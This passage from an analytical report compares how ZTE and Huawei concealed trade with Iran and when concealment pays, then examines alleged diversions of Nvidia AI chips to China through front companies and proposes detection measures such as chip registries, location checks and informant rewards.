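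| First official action | Spring 2012, Commerce subpoena | None before the settlements, though the 2012 investigation was still open | 2 February 2018, BIS request | 1 December 2018, Meng's arrest |
| Final finding | 22 March 2017, guilty plea | 22 March 2017, guilty plea | 15 April 2018, denial order | 24 November 2026, verdict (appeal expected) |
| Start to exposure | 2 years 2 months | 2 years 7 months | 1 year 4 months | 5 years 1 month |
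| Exposure to finding | 5 years | 2 weeks | None | 13 years 11 months |

Some of these dates are debatable. ZTE decided to return to Iran in November 2013, eight months before the first consignment. The investigation of Huawei had begun by late 2016, two years before Meng's arrest, but nobody has published the exact start date.

Officials also knew about ZTE's later deceptions before the public did. They learned of the resumed sales 20 months after the first shipment, and of the false letters after 15 months.

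Most of the difference in the last row is because ZTE confessed and supplied much of the evidence against itself, while Huawei contested everything. The Huawei case also included almost three years of extradition hearings and a new set of charges in 2020.

### Finding the trade and finding its owner

Business documents were the main evidence of the forbidden trade. Reuters obtained ZTE's contract and packing list, and later Huawei's offer to MCCI, the Iranian mobile operator. In 2016, more than three years after Reuters began writing about Skycom, HSBC's compliance staff discovered dollar payments to Huawei's workers in Iran.

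Most of the other evidence concerned who was responsible. Ashley Yablon, the lawyer at ZTE's American subsidiary, told the FBI how the company planned to respond to a trade that Reuters had already reported. ZTE's two internal papers linked its leaders to the use of front companies. The file on Meng's device and her admissions in 2021 concerned Huawei's control of Skycom, whose business in Iran was already public. BIS's request for bonus records in 2018 uncovered the false letters but no trade.

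No customs officer or export inspector seems to have found any of the Iranian trade, even though Hong Kong's port authorities had confiscated ZTE's goods four times, and BIS had inspected the company on site before August 2011. US officials were much more effective once they had a company's name and could issue subpoenas.

The front companies hid different things. ZTE's work in Iran was public in 2010, and Beijing 8-Star was supposed to distance ZTE only from the American goods, which a single packing list revealed. Skycom's business in Iran was also public, and Huawei hid only its control of the company. Reporters used company records and accounts of staff badges to suggest that Huawei controlled Skycom, but prosecutors relied on Meng's admissions and bank records to prove it. Far East Cable hid both the American goods and ZTE's part in selling them, and no outsider seems to have found that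 trade before ZTE confessed.

Even a well-chosen front company leaves traces. The customer needs an accurate list of the goods, the engineers know who gives them orders, and the money has to get back to the owner. These traces often lead an investigator only as far as the front company, because the documents and people that could identify the owner are usually abroad. A front company therefore makes it harder to prove who is responsible than to discover the trade. For Huawei, this protection lasted until Meng's admissions, almost nine years after the first Reuters article.

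### How denials became offences

Both companies responded to the Reuters articles with denials or reassurances, then repeated them to people it was a crime to lie to. ZTE repeated them to US officials. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said ZTE made false statements when the government first caught it, again during its reprieve from the Entity List, and again during its probation (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

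The cover-up made up a large part of the charges against ZTE. Leaving aside North Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) charged six years of exports to Iran as one violation and ZTE's efforts to obstruct and delay the investigation as 96. Two of the three criminal counts also concerned the cover-up. The number of counts depends partly on how the charges were drafted, and BIS did not say how much of its penalty was for lying.

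Lies to officials are often easier to prove than exports. The false-statement count in the U.S. Department of Justice's plea papers required a false, material statement that ZTE made knowingly and in order to mislead. Federal agents were in the room when ZTE's lawyers made the statements, but they still needed inside evidence that ZTE's managers had known the truth, which ZTE provided when it confessed. To prove the exports, the agents needed purchasing and shipping records from Shenzhen.

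Huawei first made its denials to a news agency. "After the media started questioning Huawei's operations in Iran, so did Huawei's banks," the prosecutor Meredith Arfa told the jury, as Cybernews reported. Huawei gave the banks much the same answers, but lying to a bank can be a crime, while lying to a news agency normally is not.

Huawei gave false answers about more than who owned Skycom. It also claimed that it had begun restricting its Iranian business in 2011 and that it did not help Iran's government, military or intelligence agencies, according to Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran, bank fraud*. The Justice Department said in its account of the trial that Huawei had helped Zaeim, an Iranian intelligence body, monitor and censor the internet.

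Both companies were tempted to lie because telling the truth would have hurt them immediately. Huawei could have lost its bank accounts in 2013, and ZTE could have faced heavier penalties in 2014, whereas punishment for lying was uncertain and years away.

### ZTE's obstruction and Huawei's acquittal

The plea papers define obstruction of justice as acting corruptly, with the specific intent to impede a grand jury investigation that the accused knows about. ZTE's admissions met this definition. Its chief executive had ordered the Iranian data hidden, and about 13 employees had removed it from the databases.

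Prosecutors had no such confession from Huawei. They alleged it had moved witnesses to China and destroyed or hidden evidence. In her closing argument, Arfa accused Huawei's leaders of "trying to interfere with the very criminal investigation that led to this case" (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jurors asked questions about this charge on 23 November and acquitted Huawei of it the next day (Lee, 2026, *VERDICTS*). This suggests they considered it with some care, though their reasons are unknown.

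The charge was conspiracy, so prosecutors had to prove that people had agreed to obstruct the investigation. A company may also call employees home for reasons unrelated to what they could tell a grand jury. Outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei obstructed the investigation and prosecutors failed to prove it, or whether no obstruction happened, so it would be unfair to conclude that Huawei hid its obstruction better than ZTE.

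ZTE's disclosure gave prosecutors most of what they needed for the obstruction count, but it also helped ZTE settle within a year and keep its American suppliers. That was probably worth far more to the company than avoiding one more conviction.

### When does concealment pay?

Suppose a company gains G from a forbidden trade if nobody detects it and takes a net loss of L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, the company's expected gain is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L).

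A company has usually already made its gain (G) by the time it is caught, so its net loss (L) is the total cost of being caught minus G. The total cost is therefore G + L. If a trade brings in $100 million and being caught costs $1 billion, concealment is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 10%.

ZTE's gain is uncertain. A low estimate is $143 million, the amount it forfeited, which prosecutors and ZTE probably treated as its gain. A high estimate is $488 million, the combined price of the 2010 TCI contract, Tamin's first purchase order and the 2013 agreement with Far East Cable. The high estimate surely overstates the gain because it doesn't subtract ZTE's costs.

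The cost of being caught is better documented. ZTE paid $892 million in 2017 and another $1 billion in 2018 to end the supply ban, which also lost it business. Fortune (2017) reported that ZTE would have earned 3.8 billion yuan in 2016 without the fine. If it would otherwise have earned the same in 2018, its loss of about 7 billion yuan that year left it 10.8 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion, worse off. Subtracting the $1 billion payment leaves roughly $600 million as the cost of the ban itself.

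| Cost of being caught | Concealment pays below this chance of detection, if the gain was $143m | The same, if the gain was $488m |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 penalties only: $0.89bn | 16% | 55% |
| With the 2018 payment: $1.89bn | 8% | 26% |
| With business lost in the ban: about $2.5bn | 6% | 19% |

The top row is the best guide to whether the Iranian trade itself was a sensible gamble. BIS imposed the ban because of the later letters, so a ZTE manager weighing the trade in 2013 had little reason to factor it in. Even the $892 million was partly punishment for the North Korean shipments and the cover-up. Without these, the penalty would have been lower and concealment more attractive. The bottom row is closer to what ZTE lost from the trade and its repeated lying combined.

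A full seven-year ban would have done more than any fine to make concealment unprofitable. If it had wiped out, say, $15 billion of ZTE's value on top of the 2017 penalties, concealment would have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below about 1% to 3%. A company that expects a reprieve like President Trump's would instead use the thresholds in the table, which are several times higher.

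Delay makes concealment more attractive because the company can use the money in the meantime. Suppose ZTE could earn 10% a year on its money, paid the 2017 penalties five years after making its gain, and bore the 2018 costs a year later. The 16% threshold then rises to 26%, and the 6% threshold to about 10%. Huawei's delay is longer. At the same rate, a $1 billion penalty in September 2027 is equivalent to about $240 million in mid-2012.

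If the low estimate of ZTE's gain is right, the Iranian trade was worth hiding only if ZTE thought its chance of being caught was below 26% over the six years of trading, or about 5% in any given year.

These figures are for ZTE as a whole, but managers who win a large contract may benefit from it immediately and leave before the company pays the penalty. Four ZTE executives had to leave, but none appears to have faced charges over the Iranian sales. The people who took the gamble could have gained from it even if ZTE's shareholders lost. This may partly answer ZTE's argument in 2018 that deliberate deception would have been irrational.

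### The trade nobody found

All four episodes are on the public record because they came to light. They are weak evidence of how often concealment succeeds, since a company that hid its trade well would not appear in any court file.

The typical time to discovery is also probably longer than these cases suggest, because they leave out any schemes that are still secret. ZTE's first Iranian sales stayed hidden for 26 months, but some schemes may never come out.

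There appears to be no good estimate of how much sanctions evasion goes undetected. The closest research concerns other corporate crimes. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002. These companies came under unusual scrutiny, so more of their existing frauds were discovered than at similar companies. They used the difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

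Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a price-fixing cartel's chance of being caught in any year was at most 13% to 17%. This is a maximum because they could study only cartels that the authorities had caught. At those rates, the chance of being caught within six years would be 57% to 67%.

If ZTE had a one-in-three chance of being caught, hiding the sales was a bad gamble at the low estimate of its gain, even allowing for delay, but a good one at the high estimate. Whether the gamble was good therefore depends on how profitable the contracts were, which nobody outside the company knows.

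The true chance of getting caught may well have been below one in three. Large American companies have outside auditors, short sellers and shareholders who can sue, and a cartel member can win leniency by reporting the others. Fewer people had a reason to look into a Chinese company's sales to Iran. But building a national phone network involves hundreds of people and a lot of paperwork, so it is harder to hide than a few crates of chips.

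ZTE's figures give a rough idea of how much an outsider might miss, though this is only one case. Its sales to TCI before 2013, the subject of the first Reuters article, contained about $11.5 million of American goods, or 36% of the $32.2 million that prosecutors eventually counted. The rest went to Tamin or was sold after ZTE resumed the trade. The full total emerged only because ZTE had to open its records, and the 283 shipments to North Korea also appear to have become public only with the settlements.

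### Was the enforcement political, or too late?

Huawei called itself "a prosecutorial target in search of a crime" when it asked Judge Donnelly to dismiss most of the charges, Business Standard reported. The criminal case and the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against Chinese theft of intellectual property, both began in 2018. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, after critics said it amounted to racial profiling. Savage Minds' *Huawei Convicted in US Trial* links the charges to President Trump's trade war and notes that the Entity List contains over 1,100 Chinese companies, more than from any other country.

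Politics may well have affected when and how hard the United States pursued Huawei, and a political motive might make the choice of defendants unfair. But it would not mean that Skycom was independent or that ZTE's letters were true. Reuters had written about Skycom more than five years before the charges, and the investigation began before Trump took office. Judge Donnelly told prospective jurors that China and the Communist Party were "not on trial", according to Lee, and the jury rejected the broadest charge. ZTE had admitted its conduct. The clearest political intervention in either case was the lifting of ZTE's supply ban, which helped the company.

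The complaint that the verdict came too late is stronger. Skycom no longer existed by the end of 2017, so the conviction could not stop its trade. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said Huawei had "weathered years of sanctions" and that the verdict would strengthen Beijing's resolve to support it (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). Huawei's revenue in 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion), or about $1 billion every three days. ZTE's 2017 penalties, by contrast, equaled more than a year and a half of the profit it would otherwise have made.

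After Washington tightened its controls in 2020, Huawei's revenue fell from about 891 billion yuan that year to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. In 2025 revenue was still slightly below the 2020 level. According to the Washington Examiner's *Huawei fraud trial set to begin over Iran dealings*, the Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 over national security concerns and its alleged crimes. Some of the lost revenue is therefore a cost of the Iranian business and of hiding it, but nobody can say how much, because the United States might have restricted Huawei on security grounds alone.

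## Front companies and the hidden purchase of AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese buyers have still obtained many of these chips, often through companies abroad that ordered them in their own names, much as Far East Cable signed contracts for ZTE. These cases are the closest public evidence on covert compute, meaning AI hardware that someone assembles and runs in secret.

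The evidence is better on buying chips than on hiding a working cluster. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026), so the buyers have had no reason to hide them from their own government.

### What US rules allow in late 2026

A company needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Its chance of getting one depends on how powerful the chip is and where the shipment starts. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and for equivalent or weaker chips, whose licence applications would normally have been denied before. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The change did not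 cover more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200 and B300.

The revised license review policy does not extend to chips that are already abroad. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports to China, so an exporter may get a license to ship an H200 there from California but hardly ever from Malaysia.

BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

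The same rule covers chips that never enter China. Before the rule, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power in foreign data centres without breaking US rules. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

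### The servers sold to a company in Bangkok

The largest alleged diversion of finished chips involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun over servers worth at least $2.5 billion (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty.

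The buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI data centres in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China through brokers. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on real equipment, then stuck them onto dummy servers for inspectors to find.

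Epoch AI estimates the whole order at about 80,000 chips, but it is unclear how many reached China. The indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly arrived there. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public, though it is unclear what first made officials suspicious.

Some officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed to run what it bought. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America". A new cloud company may order servers before its building is ready, but a 100-megawatt site needs a large building and a grid connection, so someone could have checked for it in person.

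### Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation, but US prosecutors do not appear to have charged it. According to figures quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of roughly 50,000 does not prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia missed. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

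The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department traced the inquiry to 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. The two departments did not disclose what the agents found.

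BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex is also on the list, called its inclusion a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

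Malaysia is checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix have left the country. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reported that companies have needed a Malaysian permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, and that the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix one. If customs officers find that chips left after the permit requirement began, Malaysia will have a case under its own law.

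As with Skycom, company filings did not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang stopped being its managing director in late 2023, and its filings list two other people as its only officers, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Yet US agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about servers and found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role (HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*).

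### Other cases, from a Florida property firm to a Taiwanese foundry

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that he shipped servers containing $300 million of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and gave American manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* describes one order of 27 servers for a total of about $7.6 million. If each server held eight H100s, the usual number, the price was about $35,000 a chip. At that price, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

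Proven cases are smaller. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s diverted by Hao Global, a Texas company, and notes that, according to a plea deal, the chips are believed to have reached China. Another American case involved 400 older A100 chips and Janford Realtor, a Tampa property firm. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in all four cases. A front company buys the chips, the paperwork names a customer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China.

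Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The accused also included Supermicro employees.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die (an unpackaged piece of silicon) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which it then stopped supplying. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

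Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that government officials had told him Huawei obtained more than two million of these dies. If so, this was a larger diversion than any of the server cases. However, a die still needs memory and packaging, and the finished Huawei chip is much weaker than an H100.

### How many chips have reached China?

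Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have risen steeply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of chips into the country in 2023, or possibly a few thousand. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025).

Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed and covers the period to the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, which convert a mixture of chips into the number of H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways:

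- It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and raised it for schemes nobody detected. The median was about 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. The median was about 700,000.

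Averaging the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. A similar calculation from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Combining the estimates this way assumes that their errors partly cancel, which is reasonable if the two are independent, but several of the same smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations also make up about 90% of the 282,000, and no court has ruled on either.

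The other large uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of all chip smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price in the Lui case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s. Some of the gap may have innocent explanations, because countries often classify goods differently, and Malaysia may have recorded servers that passed through Singapore as exports to Singapore. Investigators can make this comparison without an informant or leaked contract,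 but they could not have used it to detect ZTE's American parts, which were a tiny share of China's exports to Iran.

### The chips and power for one large training run

Suppose somebody wants to secretly train an AI model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest known training runs of 2025. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so finishing the run in that time takes about 145,000 chips.

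An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. The cluster would need about 18,000 servers, drawing up to 185 megawatts, or around 220 megawatts with cooling and other losses. Newer chips do more work per watt. OBON's order had nearly the same computing power as this cluster, and officials thought it needed about 100 megawatts.

The table compares the cluster with the diversion cases, using Epoch AI's H100-equivalents except for the Lui estimate. The last column shows how long the same training run would take if all the chips were in one cluster.

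| Case | H100-equivalents | Share of the 145,000 | Length of the run | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, whole order | 141,000 | 97% | 103 days | Charged, one known plea of not guilty |
| Supermicro, the $510 million said to have arrived | About 29,000 | 20% | 500 days | As above |
| Megaspeed, chips not accounted for | 111,000 | 77% | 130 days | Under investigation |
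| Lui | About 8,500 | 6% | 4.7 years | Charged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1% | 22 years | Plea deal |

The figure for the $510 million assumes the same mixture of chips as in the whole order.

One alleged scheme, which sold through a single front company, therefore handled almost enough computing power for the run. But prosecutors do not claim that the chips ended up together. They describe a network of brokers, and sellers in China told reporters that a typical order was 200 or 300 chips. Someone building a secret cluster would have to buy from many such sellers, or arrange one very large diversion and keep all the chips.

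A stricter agreement could cover even small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes international monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The 400 chips in the Janford case, equal to about 126 H100s, would be nearly eight times that threshold.

### What carries over from ZTE and Huawei

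The basic deception is the same in both cases. ZTE's suppliers thought they were filling an order for China, and Lui's suppliers allegedly thought their servers were going to a permitted country. The sellers relied on the buyers' statements about where the goods would go and were separated from the real customers by a chain of resales.

Purchase records are likely to be even more useful for chips. ZTE's most important records were in Shenzhen, but Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips in these cases, keeps its sales records within reach of a US subpoena. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the records request in that inquiry. Sales records identify the buyer but don't show where the chips are now.

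The payments are also much larger. ZTE sent Iran less than $40 million of American goods in six years, while the Supermicro servers cost over 60 times as much. In most industries an unknown company would have trouble explaining a payment of that size, but in AI such payments have become fairly normal. The AI boom has therefore made it easier to pass off a new front company as a real business. 8-Star's obscurity put American exporters off, whereas OBON, also little known, was able to order billions of dollars of servers. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a single year.

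Some of the people accused in the chip cases worked for the sellers. In the earlier case, ZTE deceived its American suppliers, and none of their employees faced charges. If the allegations against the Supermicro and Nvidia employees are true, some of the people who should have questioned the orders helped arrange them. Better customer checks would not have stopped an employee who already knew the customer's answers were false.

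### What is different about a cluster

ZTE and Huawei worked openly in Iran and had to hide only the American parts or who owned a front company. A covert AI cluster has no public customers, and its owner would want to hide the cluster's existence.

The cluster, however, stays in one place for months and draws 100 to 200 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. This narrows the search but doesn't settle it, because a large aluminium smelter draws more power and an ordinary data centre looks much the same from above, and China has many of both. Proving which chips are inside a building is also harder than finding it. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Engadget, operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips.

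Each concealment by ZTE and Huawei lasted more than a year before the public learned of it, but the training run takes only 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find the cluster while its owner was still buying chips and building the site, a stage that would probably take much longer than the run.

A cluster also needs less continuing help from its supplier. The threat of a supply ban worked on ZTE because the company constantly needed new American parts. Somebody who already has 145,000 chips, and enough spares to replace those that fail, can finish the run after the supplier stops selling. A supply ban would threaten a programme more if it planned to replace its chips every few years.

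The biggest difference may be that a state is involved. ZTE and Huawei were companies with foreign banks, customers and staff, and most of the pressure that worked on them would not work on a government running a secret cluster. The government could control the customs declarations, the electricity data and the movements of its engineers. It could also pay without using dollars, and a fine would not deter it.

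### Would a chip registry have helped?

A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location and update the entry whenever somebody resold or moved the chip. The suspicion about Megaspeed rests largely on a comparison of imports with an inventory, and a registry would make that comparison routine. The owner would have to explain a gap of 50,000 chips within weeks instead of leaving reporters and officials to find it.

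The alleged trick with the hair dryer shows that an inspector who checks stickers against a list can count a dummy server as a real one. To prevent this, the registry would need an identity stored inside the chip, and the inspector would have to switch the machine on to read it.

Electricity use offers another check. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips would draw perhaps 80 megawatts if they were all running, so an operator claiming to use them would have to show a matching electricity bill.

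A registry that begins with finished chips would have missed the Sophgo dies. For a registry to catch them, TSMC would have to report the dies as they left its factory, and somebody would have to check that the named designer had ordered them for itself. BIS already presumes that advanced chips from designers it has not approved are restricted data-centre chips, and its November 2026 rule made this presumption harder to overcome. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, a new registry would also start out missing chips equal to more than four of the clusters in the example, which had already been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

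### Checking a chip's location

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Bangkok is over 800 kilometres from China. A computer there could have confirmed that OBON's servers were not in China if their chips had answered within 5 milliseconds.

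A slow response proves less than a fast one, because ordinary network delays have the same effect as distance. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond at all. The check is therefore useful mainly if owners must have their chips respond regularly and an unexplained failure to respond leads to an inspection or a halt to further sales. The secret key must also stay inside the chip, or another machine could respond in its place.

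Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A customer planning to divert chips would presumably not install it, so it would have to be compulsory to help much in cases like OBON's.

Location checks also don't prevent remote use. A chip in Malaysia can correctly report its location while a hidden customer in China uses it. The November 2026 rule addresses this through ownership checks. Exporters should keep records of whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by companies in the restricted countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). HSBC likewise needed to know who owned or controlled Skycom in 2013. A rule that lets a data centre rely on its customer's own statement about ownership would allow it to repeat the bank's mistake.

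### Banks and informants

In 2023 the US Treasury and BIS asked American banks to flag payments that might involve export-control evasion anywhere in the world. These reports are most promising when a payment does not fit the company making it, such as a property firm buying AI servers. They would be less useful against a cloud company, because cloud companies normally buy chips with other people's money. Before financing a cloud company's order, a bank could ask for evidence that the company has a building and a power contract. For OBON, this would have been a better test than any pattern in the payments. It would not catch a state that paid for its chips through its own banks.

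Informants could reveal things that payments and shipping papers do not, including what the chips are for. Diverting thousands of servers takes sales staff, brokers, drivers and technicians, any of whom might talk. But informants have had little to gain. Ashley Yablon, for example, received no reward for informing on ZTE. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. Even 10% of a fine the size of ZTE's first would be almost $90 million.

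Such a reward might well appeal to an employee of a server maker or a broker in Singapore. It is less likely to persuade an engineer at a secret government site, who could not easily leave the country or protect relatives who stayed behind. There may also be no fine to fund the reward.

Research on verifying AI agreements faces the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been thoroughly tested. The built-in features and attached devices are useful mainly for chips that inspectors already know about. To find an undeclared cluster, inspectors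 would depend more on purchase records, satellite images and people willing to talk.
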